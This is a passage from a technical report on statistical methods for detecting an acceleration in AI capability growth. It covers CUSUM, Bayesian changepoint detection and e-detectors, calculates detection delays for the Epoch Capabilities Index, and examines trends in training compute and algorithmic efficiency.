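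The analyst usually re-estimates the old rate before each forecast, which makes detection even harder. After a change, each fast month raises the estimate, so the forecast errors shrink. In this example, if growth speeds up at the start of monitoring, the average path never reaches the boundary, and an alarm occurs only if chance errors push the path across it.

In *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, Otto and Breitung (2020) explain that forecast errors from before the break add only noise to the sum. They therefore add up the errors backwards from the latest observation to every possible starting date, so that the informative errors come first. In their analysis, this detects changes much sooner than the original method. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) instead compare estimates from a moving window of recent data, which did well in simulations when the change came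 late. Page's reset to zero also limits the influence of older data.

The boundary also relies on assumptions about the historical data. *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) describes the starting point as a period in which the relationship is known to be stable. The theory assumes that this period is long and that the errors are uncorrelated. Corrections for correlation exist, but Otto and Breitung warn that these can distort the false alarm rate in small samples. Otto and Breitung's conditions rule out time as an explanatory variable, so an analyst would have to monitor growth figures rather than deviations from a trend line.

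### Testing the last few observations

The end-of-sample test that Hansen applied to US output compares how poorly the model fits the latest few observations with how poorly it fits earlier stretches of the data. Andrews (2002) designed the test, in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, to work with even one observation after the suspected break. Unlike Chow's test, it allows errors to be correlated and to have any distribution, provided that they behave the same way throughout the record.

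If the test covers the last three observations, reaching the 5% level requires at least 19 earlier overlapping stretches of three, or 24 observations in total. Collecting that many takes six years if four record-setting models are released each year, or about three and a half years if seven are. The test is also designed to be run only once, so repeating it at every release raises the false alarm rate, as it would with any other one-off test.

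### Bayesian online changepoint detection

A Bayesian method replaces the alarm threshold with a probability that the analyst can update indefinitely. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Every possible run length has a probability, and each new observation updates them all:

1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new observation is, given only the data since that run began.
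2. Allow for the run to continue. Multiply its probability by that likelihood and by the assumed chance of no change, and increase the run length by one.
3. Allow for the run to end. Multiply each run's probability by the same likelihood and by the assumed chance of a change, and assign the sum over all runs to a run length of zero.
4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

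While growth is steady, most of the probability stays with one long run. After a change, forecasts based on that run become poor, and short runs that contain only recent data gain probability.

In the simplest version, the chance of a change is 1/λ at every observation, where λ is the average number of observations between changes. The probability of a run length of exactly zero is then 1/λ whatever the data, because steps 2 and 3 use the same likelihood. An analyst should therefore look at the total probability of all short runs, which responds to a change only after further observations.

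Adams and MacKay chose λ themselves, setting it to 250 for daily share returns, or about one change per trading year, and to 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. The choice has a large effect in a short record. In the monthly growth example, an analyst who expects a change every year instead of every ten years needs 2.3 fewer units of evidence to favour a change at any given date, or about 19 fewer months of data. The analyst cannot tell from the data which value is right if the record contains one change or none.

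The method also needs a prior for the growth rate in each new run. If the prior is very broad, forecasts for short runs are vague, and those runs gain probability slowly. If the prior and the noise model are correct, an analyst who waits until the probability of a change passes 95% will be wrong at most 5% of the time, however often they check and without further correction. If the assumed frequency of changes is too high, that guarantee fails, and the method has no separate limit on false alarms.

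### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that limits false alarms without a full model of the noise. Their work has a gambling interpretation. Suppose that an analyst stakes one new unit each month on growth having sped up and reinvests all earlier winnings. The total then follows the rule

M(t) = L(t) × [M(t − 1) + 1]

L(t) is the payout per unit staked in month t. It is never negative, and if growth has not changed, it averages at most 1, whatever happened in earlier months. Without a change, the analyst's holdings, M, are therefore on average no more than the total staked, which grows by one unit per month. If the analyst stops when M reaches 120, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 120 months.

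When both growth rates are known, L can be the ordinary likelihood ratio. Over the eight months in the CUSUM table, M reaches about 22, whereas it would average 8 if nothing had changed. With normal errors, a threshold of 120 gives a false alarm about every 160 months. A CUSUM with the equivalent threshold of ln(120) is much more conservative, with 140 years between false alarms. Shin and colleagues recommend the version above when the analyst cannot work out a tighter threshold.

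The errors need not be independent, normal or identically distributed. It is enough, for example, that growth stays within known bounds and that its expected value, given everything observed so far, does not exceed a stated limit. The analyst need not know the new growth rate either, because an average of several e-detectors, each designed for a different rate, is also an e-detector. Weighting five candidate rates equally requires at most ln(5), or 1.6, extra units of evidence, which is about 13 months in the example.

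Shin and colleagues tested the method on the basketball team the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed the team's average margin per game was at most −1 point before any change, looked for a rise above +1, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. A full season has 82 games, whereas 82 record-setting AI models would take 12 to 20 years to appear at recent rates.

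The condition on expected growth is weaker than independence, but AI data can still violate it. If measurement error makes one model's score too low, the next growth figure will probably be too high, so growth can exceed the limit even when the trend hasn't changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) removes a different requirement by letting both the old and the new behaviour be unknown members of the same class.

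### What a few releases a year can support

| Method | Old growth rate | New growth rate | Errors | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Known | Known | Independent, known distribution | Average time to the first |
| Widening boundary | Estimated from a long, stable history | Not needed | Uncorrelated | Chance of ever having one |
| End-of-sample test | Estimated from the earlier record | Not needed | Same behaviour throughout | 5% for a single test |
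| Bayesian online detection | Prior | Prior, plus assumed frequency of changes | Independent within a run, known family | Only if the prior is right |
| E-detector | Upper limit | Range of candidates | No predictable growth above the limit | Average time to the first |

Knowing the old growth rate is the hardest requirement to meet. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, notes that most research sets the false alarm rate for a specified distribution of the data before the change. After three years of data with permanent monthly shocks of 0.15, the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.025 a month. If the estimated old rate and the assumed new rate are both too low by that amount, the average time to a false alarm falls from 120 months to about 49. If both are too high by that amount, the delay in detecting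 a change rises from 16 months to about 26. METR's change of task set in January 2026 moved the estimated growth rate of its time horizon by more than one such standard error, about 0.033 a month.

Not knowing the new growth rate is less of a problem, because an analyst can design the CUSUM for the smallest speed-up that would matter, and a larger one will trigger the alarm sooner. The assumed frequency of changes is a judgement, but the analyst can show results for several values, such as one change every two, five or ten years.

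The formulas can easily accommodate irregular release dates. If permanent shocks accumulate steadily over time, the CUSUM score becomes 3.29 × (growth − 0.136 × months since the last release), and after a change the information still averages 0.12 a month. Irregular dates cause more trouble in a frontier series, because a long wait for the next record is evidence of slow growth, but the CUSUM doesn't change until that record arrives. Every growth figure in a frontier series is also positive by construction, so the normal distribution describes the figures poorly.

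The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for the same reason, and because models share tasks and benchmarks. A sensible solution is to set the threshold by simulation, as the bootstrap does for the sup-F test. The simulated series should follow the rule for records and cover both temporary and permanent noise, and the analyst should re-estimate the old rate in each one. The thresholds will be higher than the textbook ones, and detection will take longer.

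Monitoring several series at once may reveal a change sooner. Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, monitored about 80 components of UK retail price inflation for breaks that occurred at about the same time. Their method signalled a possible break in 2005 that tests on the overall index would have missed, although they did not consider the evidence overwhelming. A similar approach could be used with measures of AI capability, but there are far fewer of them, and one unusual model can raise several at once.

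## How long confirmation takes and how often the alarm is false

The delay of a monitoring method depends on thresholds that often have to come from simulation. For a single test at a chosen time, a short formula gives the delay and shows which features of a series make a change slow to confirm. Suppose growth speeds up by d a year at a known date, and the analyst already knows the old trend line. The formula then gives T, the number of years that must pass before the test is likely to detect the change.

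### The delay with passing noise

An observation made t years after the break lies d·t above the old line on average, plus its own error of typical size σ. The analyst estimates d by fitting a line to these deviations that starts from zero at the break. The squared standard error of that estimate is σ² divided by the sum of t² over all observations since the break. With n evenly spaced observations a year, the sum is approximately nT³/3, so

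standard error of d = σ·√(3/(nT³))

To keep false alarms rare, the test reports a change only if the estimate exceeds zα standard errors. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a speed-up, zα is 1.645. For 80% power, the true d must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that cutoff, and this second number is zβ. Setting d equal to zα + zβ standard errors and solving for T gives

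T = [3σ²(zα + zβ)²/(n d²)]^(1/3)

In the first section's example, growth rose by 0.05 a month, the scatter was 0.20, and observations came every two months. The formula gives a delay of 8.4 months, or about four observations.

The cube root comes from the way evidence builds up. An observation made twice as long after the break has twice the expected deviation and provides four times the evidence, and new observations keep arriving. Total evidence therefore grows with the cube of the elapsed time, and seven-eighths of it comes in the second half of the wait. This makes T fairly insensitive to its inputs, so even an eightfold increase in the number of observations only halves the delay.

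### The delay with permanent shocks

If shocks are permanent, their combined effect after T years has a typical size of s√T, where s is the standard deviation of one year's shocks. The faster growth has meanwhile added dT to the level. The gap is therefore d√T/s standard deviations wide, and setting this equal to zα + zβ gives

T = s²(zα + zβ)²/d²

Without a cube root, the result is more sensitive to its inputs. It no longer depends on n because measuring more often does not help when shocks are permanent, as in the regime-switching example.

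| Change in the inputs | Passing noise | Permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much noise | 59% longer | 4 times as long |
| Half the slope change | 59% longer | 4 times as long |
| Twice as many observations a year | 21% shorter | No effect |
| 95% power instead of 80% | 21% longer | 75% longer |
| 1% false alarm rate instead of 5% | 18% longer | 62% longer |

The size of the noise and the size of the change matter most in both cases. Analysts can therefore detect an AI speed-up sooner by measuring each model twice as precisely than by measuring twice as many models, if the noise comes from measurement and not from real differences between models.

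Other fields use similar calculations to plan how long to collect data. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, linked the power of a regression test on animal populations to the number of samples, their variability and the rate of change. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, included autocorrelation among the factors that determine the wait in environmental records. For shocks that fade slowly, the correction from the section on false breaks gives a rough adjustment to the wait. If half of each deviation carries over to the next observation, the correction triples σ² and makes the wait 44% longer.

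### An estimated trend and an unknown date

Both formulas assume that the analyst knows the old growth rate exactly. If the estimate comes from an earlier record of L years, with observations arriving at the same rate as after the break, the delay becomes longer according to

1/T = 1/T₀ − 1/L

where T₀ is the delay with a known trend. The rule holds for a bend with passing noise and also for a change in average growth with permanent shocks. An earlier record twice as long as T₀ doubles the wait. If the earlier record is no longer than T₀, the test never reaches the intended power. However precisely later data pin down the new growth rate, the old one stays too uncertain for the comparison.

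Not knowing the break date raises the cutoff. For a search over the middle 70% of 17 evenly spaced observations, the geometric bound used earlier gives a 5% cutoff of about 8.8 for a bend. A cutoff of 8.85 on the F statistic corresponds to a zα of 2.97 instead of 1.645, which makes the wait for confirmation a third longer with passing noise and 2.4 times as long with permanent shocks. Both estimates of the wait are slightly too high, because an alarm at a neighbouring break date also counts.

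Trimming adds a separate delay. Suppose that growth speeds up after four years of data and that the analyst excludes the first and last 15% of the record as possible break dates. The true date becomes a candidate only when the first four years make up 85% of the record, which takes another 4 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months. Until then, the search cannot identify the true date, however large the change is. If growth speeds up after ten years of data instead, the wait is about 21 months.

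The search can still raise an alarm during those 8.5 months, but it will give the wrong date. Six months after a slope change, a bend placed at the latest permitted date has about 96% of the t-statistic of a bend placed at the true date. For a level shift, the figure is 84%. So for slope changes, trimming delays finding the correct date much more than it delays the alarm.

### The wait for the capability index

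The Epoch Capabilities Index provides real values for these formulas. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025, which is about 4.25 models a year. The slope rose by about 7 points a year, from 8.3 to 15.5, and the quality of the fit implies a scatter of about 3 points around the line. How long would it take to confirm another rise of 7 points a year in such a series? With passing noise, a known trend and a known date,

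T = [3 × 3² × 2.487²/(4.25 × 7²)]^(1/3) = 0.93 years

or about 11 months. Searching for the date with a cutoff of 8.85 raises this to about 15 months. The table adds the effect of having to estimate the old trend.

| Length of the earlier record | Date known | Date searched |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend known exactly | 11 months | 15 months |
| 8 years | 13 months | 18 months |
| 4 years | 15 months | 21 months |
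| 2 years | 21 months | 39 months |
| 1 year | 13 years | Never |

The last row helps explain why Epoch AI had so little power to find a break in WeirdML scores, which had only about a year of earlier data. The scatter in that series may be different, but with such a short earlier record, even a small change in the inputs can lengthen the wait from months to years.

Eleven months of data at this rate contain about four record-setting models. A model's contribution to the evidence grows with the square of the time since the break, so the latest of the four supplies more than half of the total. A result that depends so heavily on one score can easily change when that model is tested on more benchmarks. The analyst must also estimate the noise from only a few models, which raises the cutoff further and adds to the delays in the table.

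However, a scatter of 3 points is probably too high for current frontier models. Three early models, Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for about three-quarters of the squared deviations from Epoch AI's fitted line. Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates for models released before 2023 because the confidence intervals are very wide.

The 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data scatter by only about 1.2 points around their trend, and about seven arrive each year. With these values, a further increase of 7 points a year in the growth rate takes about five months to confirm if the old trend and the date of the change are known. Estimating the trend from the 21 months of reasoning models raises the wait to six or seven months, and also searching for the date raises it to about ten. If growth doubled from 14 points a year to 28, confirmation would take about three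 months with a known trend and date. Only two new records would arrive in that time, which is barely enough for the formula to be useful.

These shorter waits depend on the noise being temporary. If all the variation around the reasoning trend came from permanent shocks, those shocks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points a year. Confirming a rise of 7 points a year would then take two years, even if the old growth rate were known. The reasoning record is shorter than that, so a test that had to estimate the old rate from it would never reach 80% power.

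The variations in the scores look more like temporary noise than permanent shocks. After subtracting trend growth, consecutive changes between records have a correlation of −0.56. Independent noise around a trend line would give about −0.5, and permanent shocks about zero. But there are only 12 changes, and including only record-setting models also makes the correlation more negative, because a luckily high score leaves less room for the next record to improve on it.

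### A simulated early warning

Ho and colleagues reached a much more optimistic figure by simulation. They asked whether capability scores could reveal a sudden acceleration, like the one that might follow if AI systems took over AI research, and how much data that would take.

The simulation begins with artificial models whose capabilities rise along a straight line until a chosen date and then rise faster. Benchmark difficulty keeps increasing at the original rate. In the example settings, capability would grow by 3.5 units over ten years, or 0.35 a year, without any acceleration, and each model deviates from the trend by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The simulation has 30 benchmarks and 600 models, released at random dates over the ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation keeps only scores between 5% and 95%. The paper's real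 dataset has a similar density, with 1,324 scores for 179 models.

The detector does not have access to the true capabilities. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate every model's capability from the benchmark scores, using the statistical model behind ECI.
2. Fit a line with one bend, mainly to the record-setting models, and let the data choose the date of the bend.
3. Divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold. When they applied the detector to real scores, Ho and colleagues set the threshold at two.

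They varied the size of the acceleration from twofold to eightfold, the noise from half to four times its baseline level, and the share of models that sped up from 25% to 100%. With baseline noise and all models speeding up, the detector found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

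Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on series that never accelerated. It reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They conclude that the detector can flag possible accelerations for further study but should not be used alone to decide whether growth accelerated. They call the method "ad hoc" and suggest that methods from time series analysis or sequential testing might do better. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the two-to-three-month delay but not the false alarm rate.

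The rule in step 3 explains much of the problem. A ratio of slopes does not reflect how precisely each slope is estimated, and the slope after a very recent bend is always imprecise. Suppose growth is steady, the inputs are those of the example, and the analyst knows the old trend and tests one fixed date. One month after that date, the estimated slope is at least double the old one 23% of the time. After two months, this happens only 1.7% of the time, or 30% with four times the noise. The detector also has to search for the date, which raises these rates further.

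A fixed ratio threshold also performs badly when the acceleration is real. If the threshold is two and growth exactly doubles, the estimated ratio eventually settles close to two but falls below the threshold about half the time, however much data the analyst collects. The power of a test based on the standard error of the slope change, by contrast, keeps rising as data accumulate.

### Why the simulation detects changes sooner

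The delay of two to three months in the simulation and the 11 months calculated for ECI are consistent with each other. With 60 models a year, noise of 0.05 and a slope change of 0.35, the delay formula gives

T = [3 × 0.05² × 2.487²/(60 × 0.35²)]^(1/3) = 0.18 years

or about 2.2 months. The formula also agrees with the simulation about noise. An eightfold increase should make the delay 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long, and Ho and colleagues found a factor of 4.1.

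The gap therefore comes from two differences in the data. Relative to the slope change, the four-year ECI record is three times as noisy as the simulation, which roughly doubles the delay. ECI also has 4.25 record-setting models a year, whereas the calculation above used 60, and this multiplies the delay by another 2.4. Together they make the delay five times as long.

Counting all 60 models overstates the data available to the detector, which relies mainly on the frontier. In a series with these inputs, roughly one model in five sets a record, or about 11 a year. The scatter among those models is smaller, at about 0.03, because only models with favourable errors set records. With these two values, the formula gives 2.8 months, which is still within the simulated range.

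The real frontier is sparser because real models differ far more in capability. The simulation and the actual dataset both contain roughly 60 models per year, but every simulated model lies close to the trend and has a fair chance of setting a record. In Epoch AI's data, scores range from about 50 to 154, and most new models are too small or too cheap to set a record.

The noise setting is more realistic than the comparison with the four-year record suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the ECI scale, are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so the noise setting of 0.05 units is about 1.2 points. That is close to the scatter of recent record-setting models, though somewhat more than the 0.7 points for simulated record-setters. An analyst using current scores is closer to the simulated conditions than one using the whole record since 2021,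 but still has fewer useful models.

The size of the acceleration affects detection time more in the formula than in the simulation. According to the formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, and an eightfold one about a quarter as long. Ho and colleagues were surprised to find only small differences in detection time in their simulation. One possible reason is that benchmark difficulty does not speed up in the simulation. Rapidly improving models would soon score above 95% on many benchmarks, and the simulation discards those scores, which leaves less information about the models that matter most for detecting the acceleration.

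Real accelerations may also be gradual, as Epoch AI's summary points out. If the growth rate itself rises steadily by g each year, the deviation from the old line is gt²/2, and the same derivation gives

T = [20σ²(zα + zβ)²/(n g²)]^(1/5)

With the four-year ECI values, the delay is about 17 months when the growth rate rises by 7 points per year every year, compared with 11 months for a sudden rise of the same size.

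All these delays are for a single test. Repeated testing requires a higher cutoff, and Lorden's bound limits how short the average delay can be.

### A detector for a different kind of acceleration

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports much lower false alarm rates for another simulated detector. This detector tests for a "jolt", a period when acceleration in capability is increasing (a positive third derivative). It smooths the series, estimates the derivatives, and combines the height, shape and duration of any peak.

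| Noise in the simulation | Jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These rates are not comparable with the 38%, because a jolt is a positive third derivative, not a change in growth rate. A quantity that doubles every seven months always has a positive third derivative, even though its growth rate is constant. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times.

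A logarithmic scale removes that problem, but the detector could then miss both of the patterns that researchers look for in capability scores. A single slope change has a third derivative of zero everywhere except at the bend, and a steadily rising growth rate produces a quadratic curve, whose third derivative is zero throughout.

Third derivatives are also hard to estimate. Differencing a series three times multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by 4.5, so the analyst has to smooth heavily. Smoothing a short series can hide a brief change or create the appearance of one. Orban did not run the detector on real capability data, citing a lack of suitable long records.

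### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an acceleration was to begin with, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that growth has doubled, and the detector catches 90% of real doublings and has a false alarm rate of 38%. In 1,000 such situations, growth has doubled in 100, and the detector raises an alarm in 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 342 of the 900 situations without a change. Of the 432 alarms, 90 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 10% to about 21%, not to 62%.

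The next table repeats the calculation for the best and worst false alarm rates in the simulation. It also includes a one-sided 5% test for a rise of 7 points a year in the four-year ECI series, assuming passing noise and a known trend and break date.

| Method | Power | False alarm rate | Probability of a real change after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio, lowest false alarm rate | 90% (assumed) | 14% | 42% |
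| Slope ratio, average | 90% (assumed) | 38% | 21% |
| Slope ratio, highest false alarm rate | 90% (assumed) | 54% | 16% |
| ECI test after 3 months | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| ECI test after 6 months | 25% | 5% | 36% |
| ECI test after 9 months | 56% | 5% | 56% |
| ECI test after 12 months | 87% | 5% | 66% |

An early alarm is weak evidence of a real change, even with a strict cutoff. After three months, the ECI test has a 5% false alarm rate but detects a real change only 10% of the time. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of power to the false alarm rate, which is about 2 for this test and 2.4 for the average slope-ratio detector. Waiting a year raises the ratio to 17. Even then, about a third of alarms would be false if the analyst initially gave a real change a 10% probability.

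The absence of an alarm can be more informative. If the slope-ratio detector raises no alarm, the probability of a doubling falls from 10% to about 2%, because the detector would have flagged most real doublings. If the ECI test raises no alarm after three months, the probability falls only to 9.6%. The 2% figure assumes 90% power, which would take much longer to reach on real frontier data because they are sparser and often noisier.

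The starting probability deserves as much attention as the test. Someone who expects growth to double about once a decade should start with roughly a 10% chance that it doubled within the past year. Someone with separate evidence that AI is speeding up research at a leading laboratory might start at 50%, and the average slope-ratio alarm would then raise the probability to 70%. Analysts with different starting probabilities can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data about whether growth has sped up.

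Alarms from several series can help confirm a change in growth rate if their errors are independent. Three independent alarms from detectors with 90% power and a 38% false alarm rate would raise the probability of a change from 10% to about 60%. But ECI and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, so their errors are not independent, and a second alarm adds much less evidence than it would if they were.

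## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute could provide a second signal of a change in growth rate. It measures an input to AI development, so in principle it is more independent of benchmarks, but outsiders estimate many compute figures from benchmark scores. Algorithmic efficiency is another candidate because faster research should raise it directly, though outsiders infer it from compute and capability together.

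### The eras of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The estimate used 15 systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI as saying it chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The most compute-intensive was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that cost an estimated $35 million to train.

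Growth in training compute then seemed to stop. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At the growth rate OpenAI had estimated, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and divided them into three eras. The last two eras overlap because the large models form a separate trend and used more training compute than the others.

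| Trend | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first two intervals are far apart, which is strong evidence that growth sped up. The date of the change is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 on historical grounds, because researchers were already training deep networks on graphics chips by then. Starting the era in 2012, with the image classifier AlexNet, changes the later doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

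Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their selection, of 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raises the number of large-scale models since 2016 from 20 to 32 and their doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6. The doubling time is therefore fairly stable, but this does not show that there are two groups. Any threshold would put the models with the most compute in a higher group, even if all models followed one trend with a wide scatter. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

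Their data also show how OpenAI could have arrived at 3.4 months. A line through all their models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero released in December 2017, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. A line through the later models gives 4.5 months, yet one line through the whole period gives 5.7 months, longer than either. This is possible only because the first line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. The drop is an artifact of DeepMind's Go programs, which pulled up the end of the first line and made growth before the break look too fast.

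### Tests for a more recent change

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* ran break tests on 333 estimates for notable models from 2010 to May 2024. It compared steady exponential growth with several alternatives, including a single bend at the date with the lowest BIC, and required at least ten models on each side of the break. A negative BIC difference in the table favours the bend.

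| Models | BIC difference | Break date (90% interval) | Annual growth after the break (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6 | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) | 5.6× (3.9× to over 100,000×) |
| Ten largest at any time | −38 | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) | 3.3× (2.8× to 4.1×) |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | −21 | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) | 4.2× (3.6× to 4.9×) |
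| Ten largest language models, from June 2017 | −15 | Jun 2020 (Apr 2019 to Dec 2021) | 5.0× (3.1× to 7.3×) |

For all notable models, steady growth of 4.1× a year has a better BIC than growth with a bend, but the bend had the better BIC in 42% of bootstrap samples. The upper limit in the first row is implausibly high because the break sometimes falls just before the end of the record, where a few models released within months of each other determine the new slope. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

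The evidence for a slowdown among the largest models is much stronger, though the estimated size of the slowdown depends heavily on two Go programs. Its estimated date is also within a year of the middle of the record, where permanent shocks and smooth curvature tend to produce false breaks. The only smooth alternative Epoch AI tested was hyperbolic growth, which can only accelerate, so a gradual slowdown remains possible.

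Counting the top 5 or top 20 models instead of the top 10 hardly changes the average growth rate of training compute, which stays between 5.1× and 5.5× a year. Restricting the record to language models raises it to 9.5× a year since 2017. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems around 2020, so the change in language models' growth rate need not reflect a change in the frontier as a whole.

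The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Because this is one slope fitted to the whole period, it reveals little about the past year. If growth had stopped in the last of seven years, a line fitted to evenly spaced data would still show growth of 4.6× a year, well inside the interval. Even when the 2024 analysis estimated growth since February 2022 separately, the interval ran from 1.5× to 11.8× a year.

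It is also unclear whether the largest training runs have kept growing 5× a year. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Another year of growth at that rate would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷. Growth may have slowed, or a developer may have passed that mark without disclosing enough for anyone to know. Chip supply could explain a slowdown, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024. If the largest runs grow 5× a year, their share of the supply must double every year unless training takes longer.

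### When estimation error looks like growth

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It rated only nine of the compute figures as high-precision, and none of those nine were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

For some of the others, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then used the curve to find the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score. The estimate was the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

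These errors do not average out. Newer models usually need less compute to reach the same score, so a curve fitted to older models tends to overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute this way for that reason.

In December 2026, Anthropic provided a rare check on public estimates of its models' compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that the public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out higher compute for the largest Claude models, which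 are the ones that matter for a frontier series.

As with METR's time horizons, a constant proportional error does not affect the estimated growth rate, but an error that changes over time does. For example, if true compute grows 3× a year, and outside estimates are accurate for two years and then drift upwards until they are three times too high, estimated growth will exceed 3× a year during the drift.

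| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True compute | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Estimate divided by truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Estimated compute | 1 | 3 | 9 | 47 | 243 |

Estimated growth rises from 3× to 5.2× a year in year 2, although true growth does not change. The data have no scatter around this false bend, so a stricter cutoff would not remove it. Adding more models would not help either if they all shared the same error. Correcting only the newest figures would create a false slowdown, so an analyst who learns that estimates were too high also needs to revisit the older ones.

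### Which compute to count

Until 2024, most training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models added a large amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o1, but that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pretraining compute was growing 4× to 5× a year.

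An analyst has to decide which compute series to test before looking for a break. Suppose reinforcement learning compute starts at 10% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining compute grows 4.5× a year. After six months, pretraining compute has grown 2.1-fold and the total 4.8-fold. A test on the total would detect a sharp acceleration that is absent from the pretraining series. The total would later show a slowdown too, since reinforcement learning compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long.

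Neither series includes the compute used for experiments or for answering questions, though reasoning models are designed to use more of the latter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who says that the big companies are spending a lot of compute on finding the best training recipes. A company could therefore greatly increase its research effort without training a larger model.

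OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. Using this loss avoids relying on outsiders' guesses about compute, but as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not show a speed-up in that stage.

### How researchers infer algorithmic efficiency

The simplest estimates of efficiency follow a single benchmark over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months, or grew about 2.8× a year.

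The 2025 estimate of sixfold growth by Ho and colleagues starts from an equation:

C = k·ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and k is the gain in capability from each unit increase in the log of compute. Everything else that raises capability ends up in b. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k within a family of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
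2. Calculate b for each frontier model by subtracting k·ln(F) from its capability, and measure how fast b rises. The answer was 0.297 a year.
3. Convert this rise into compute. The annual gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

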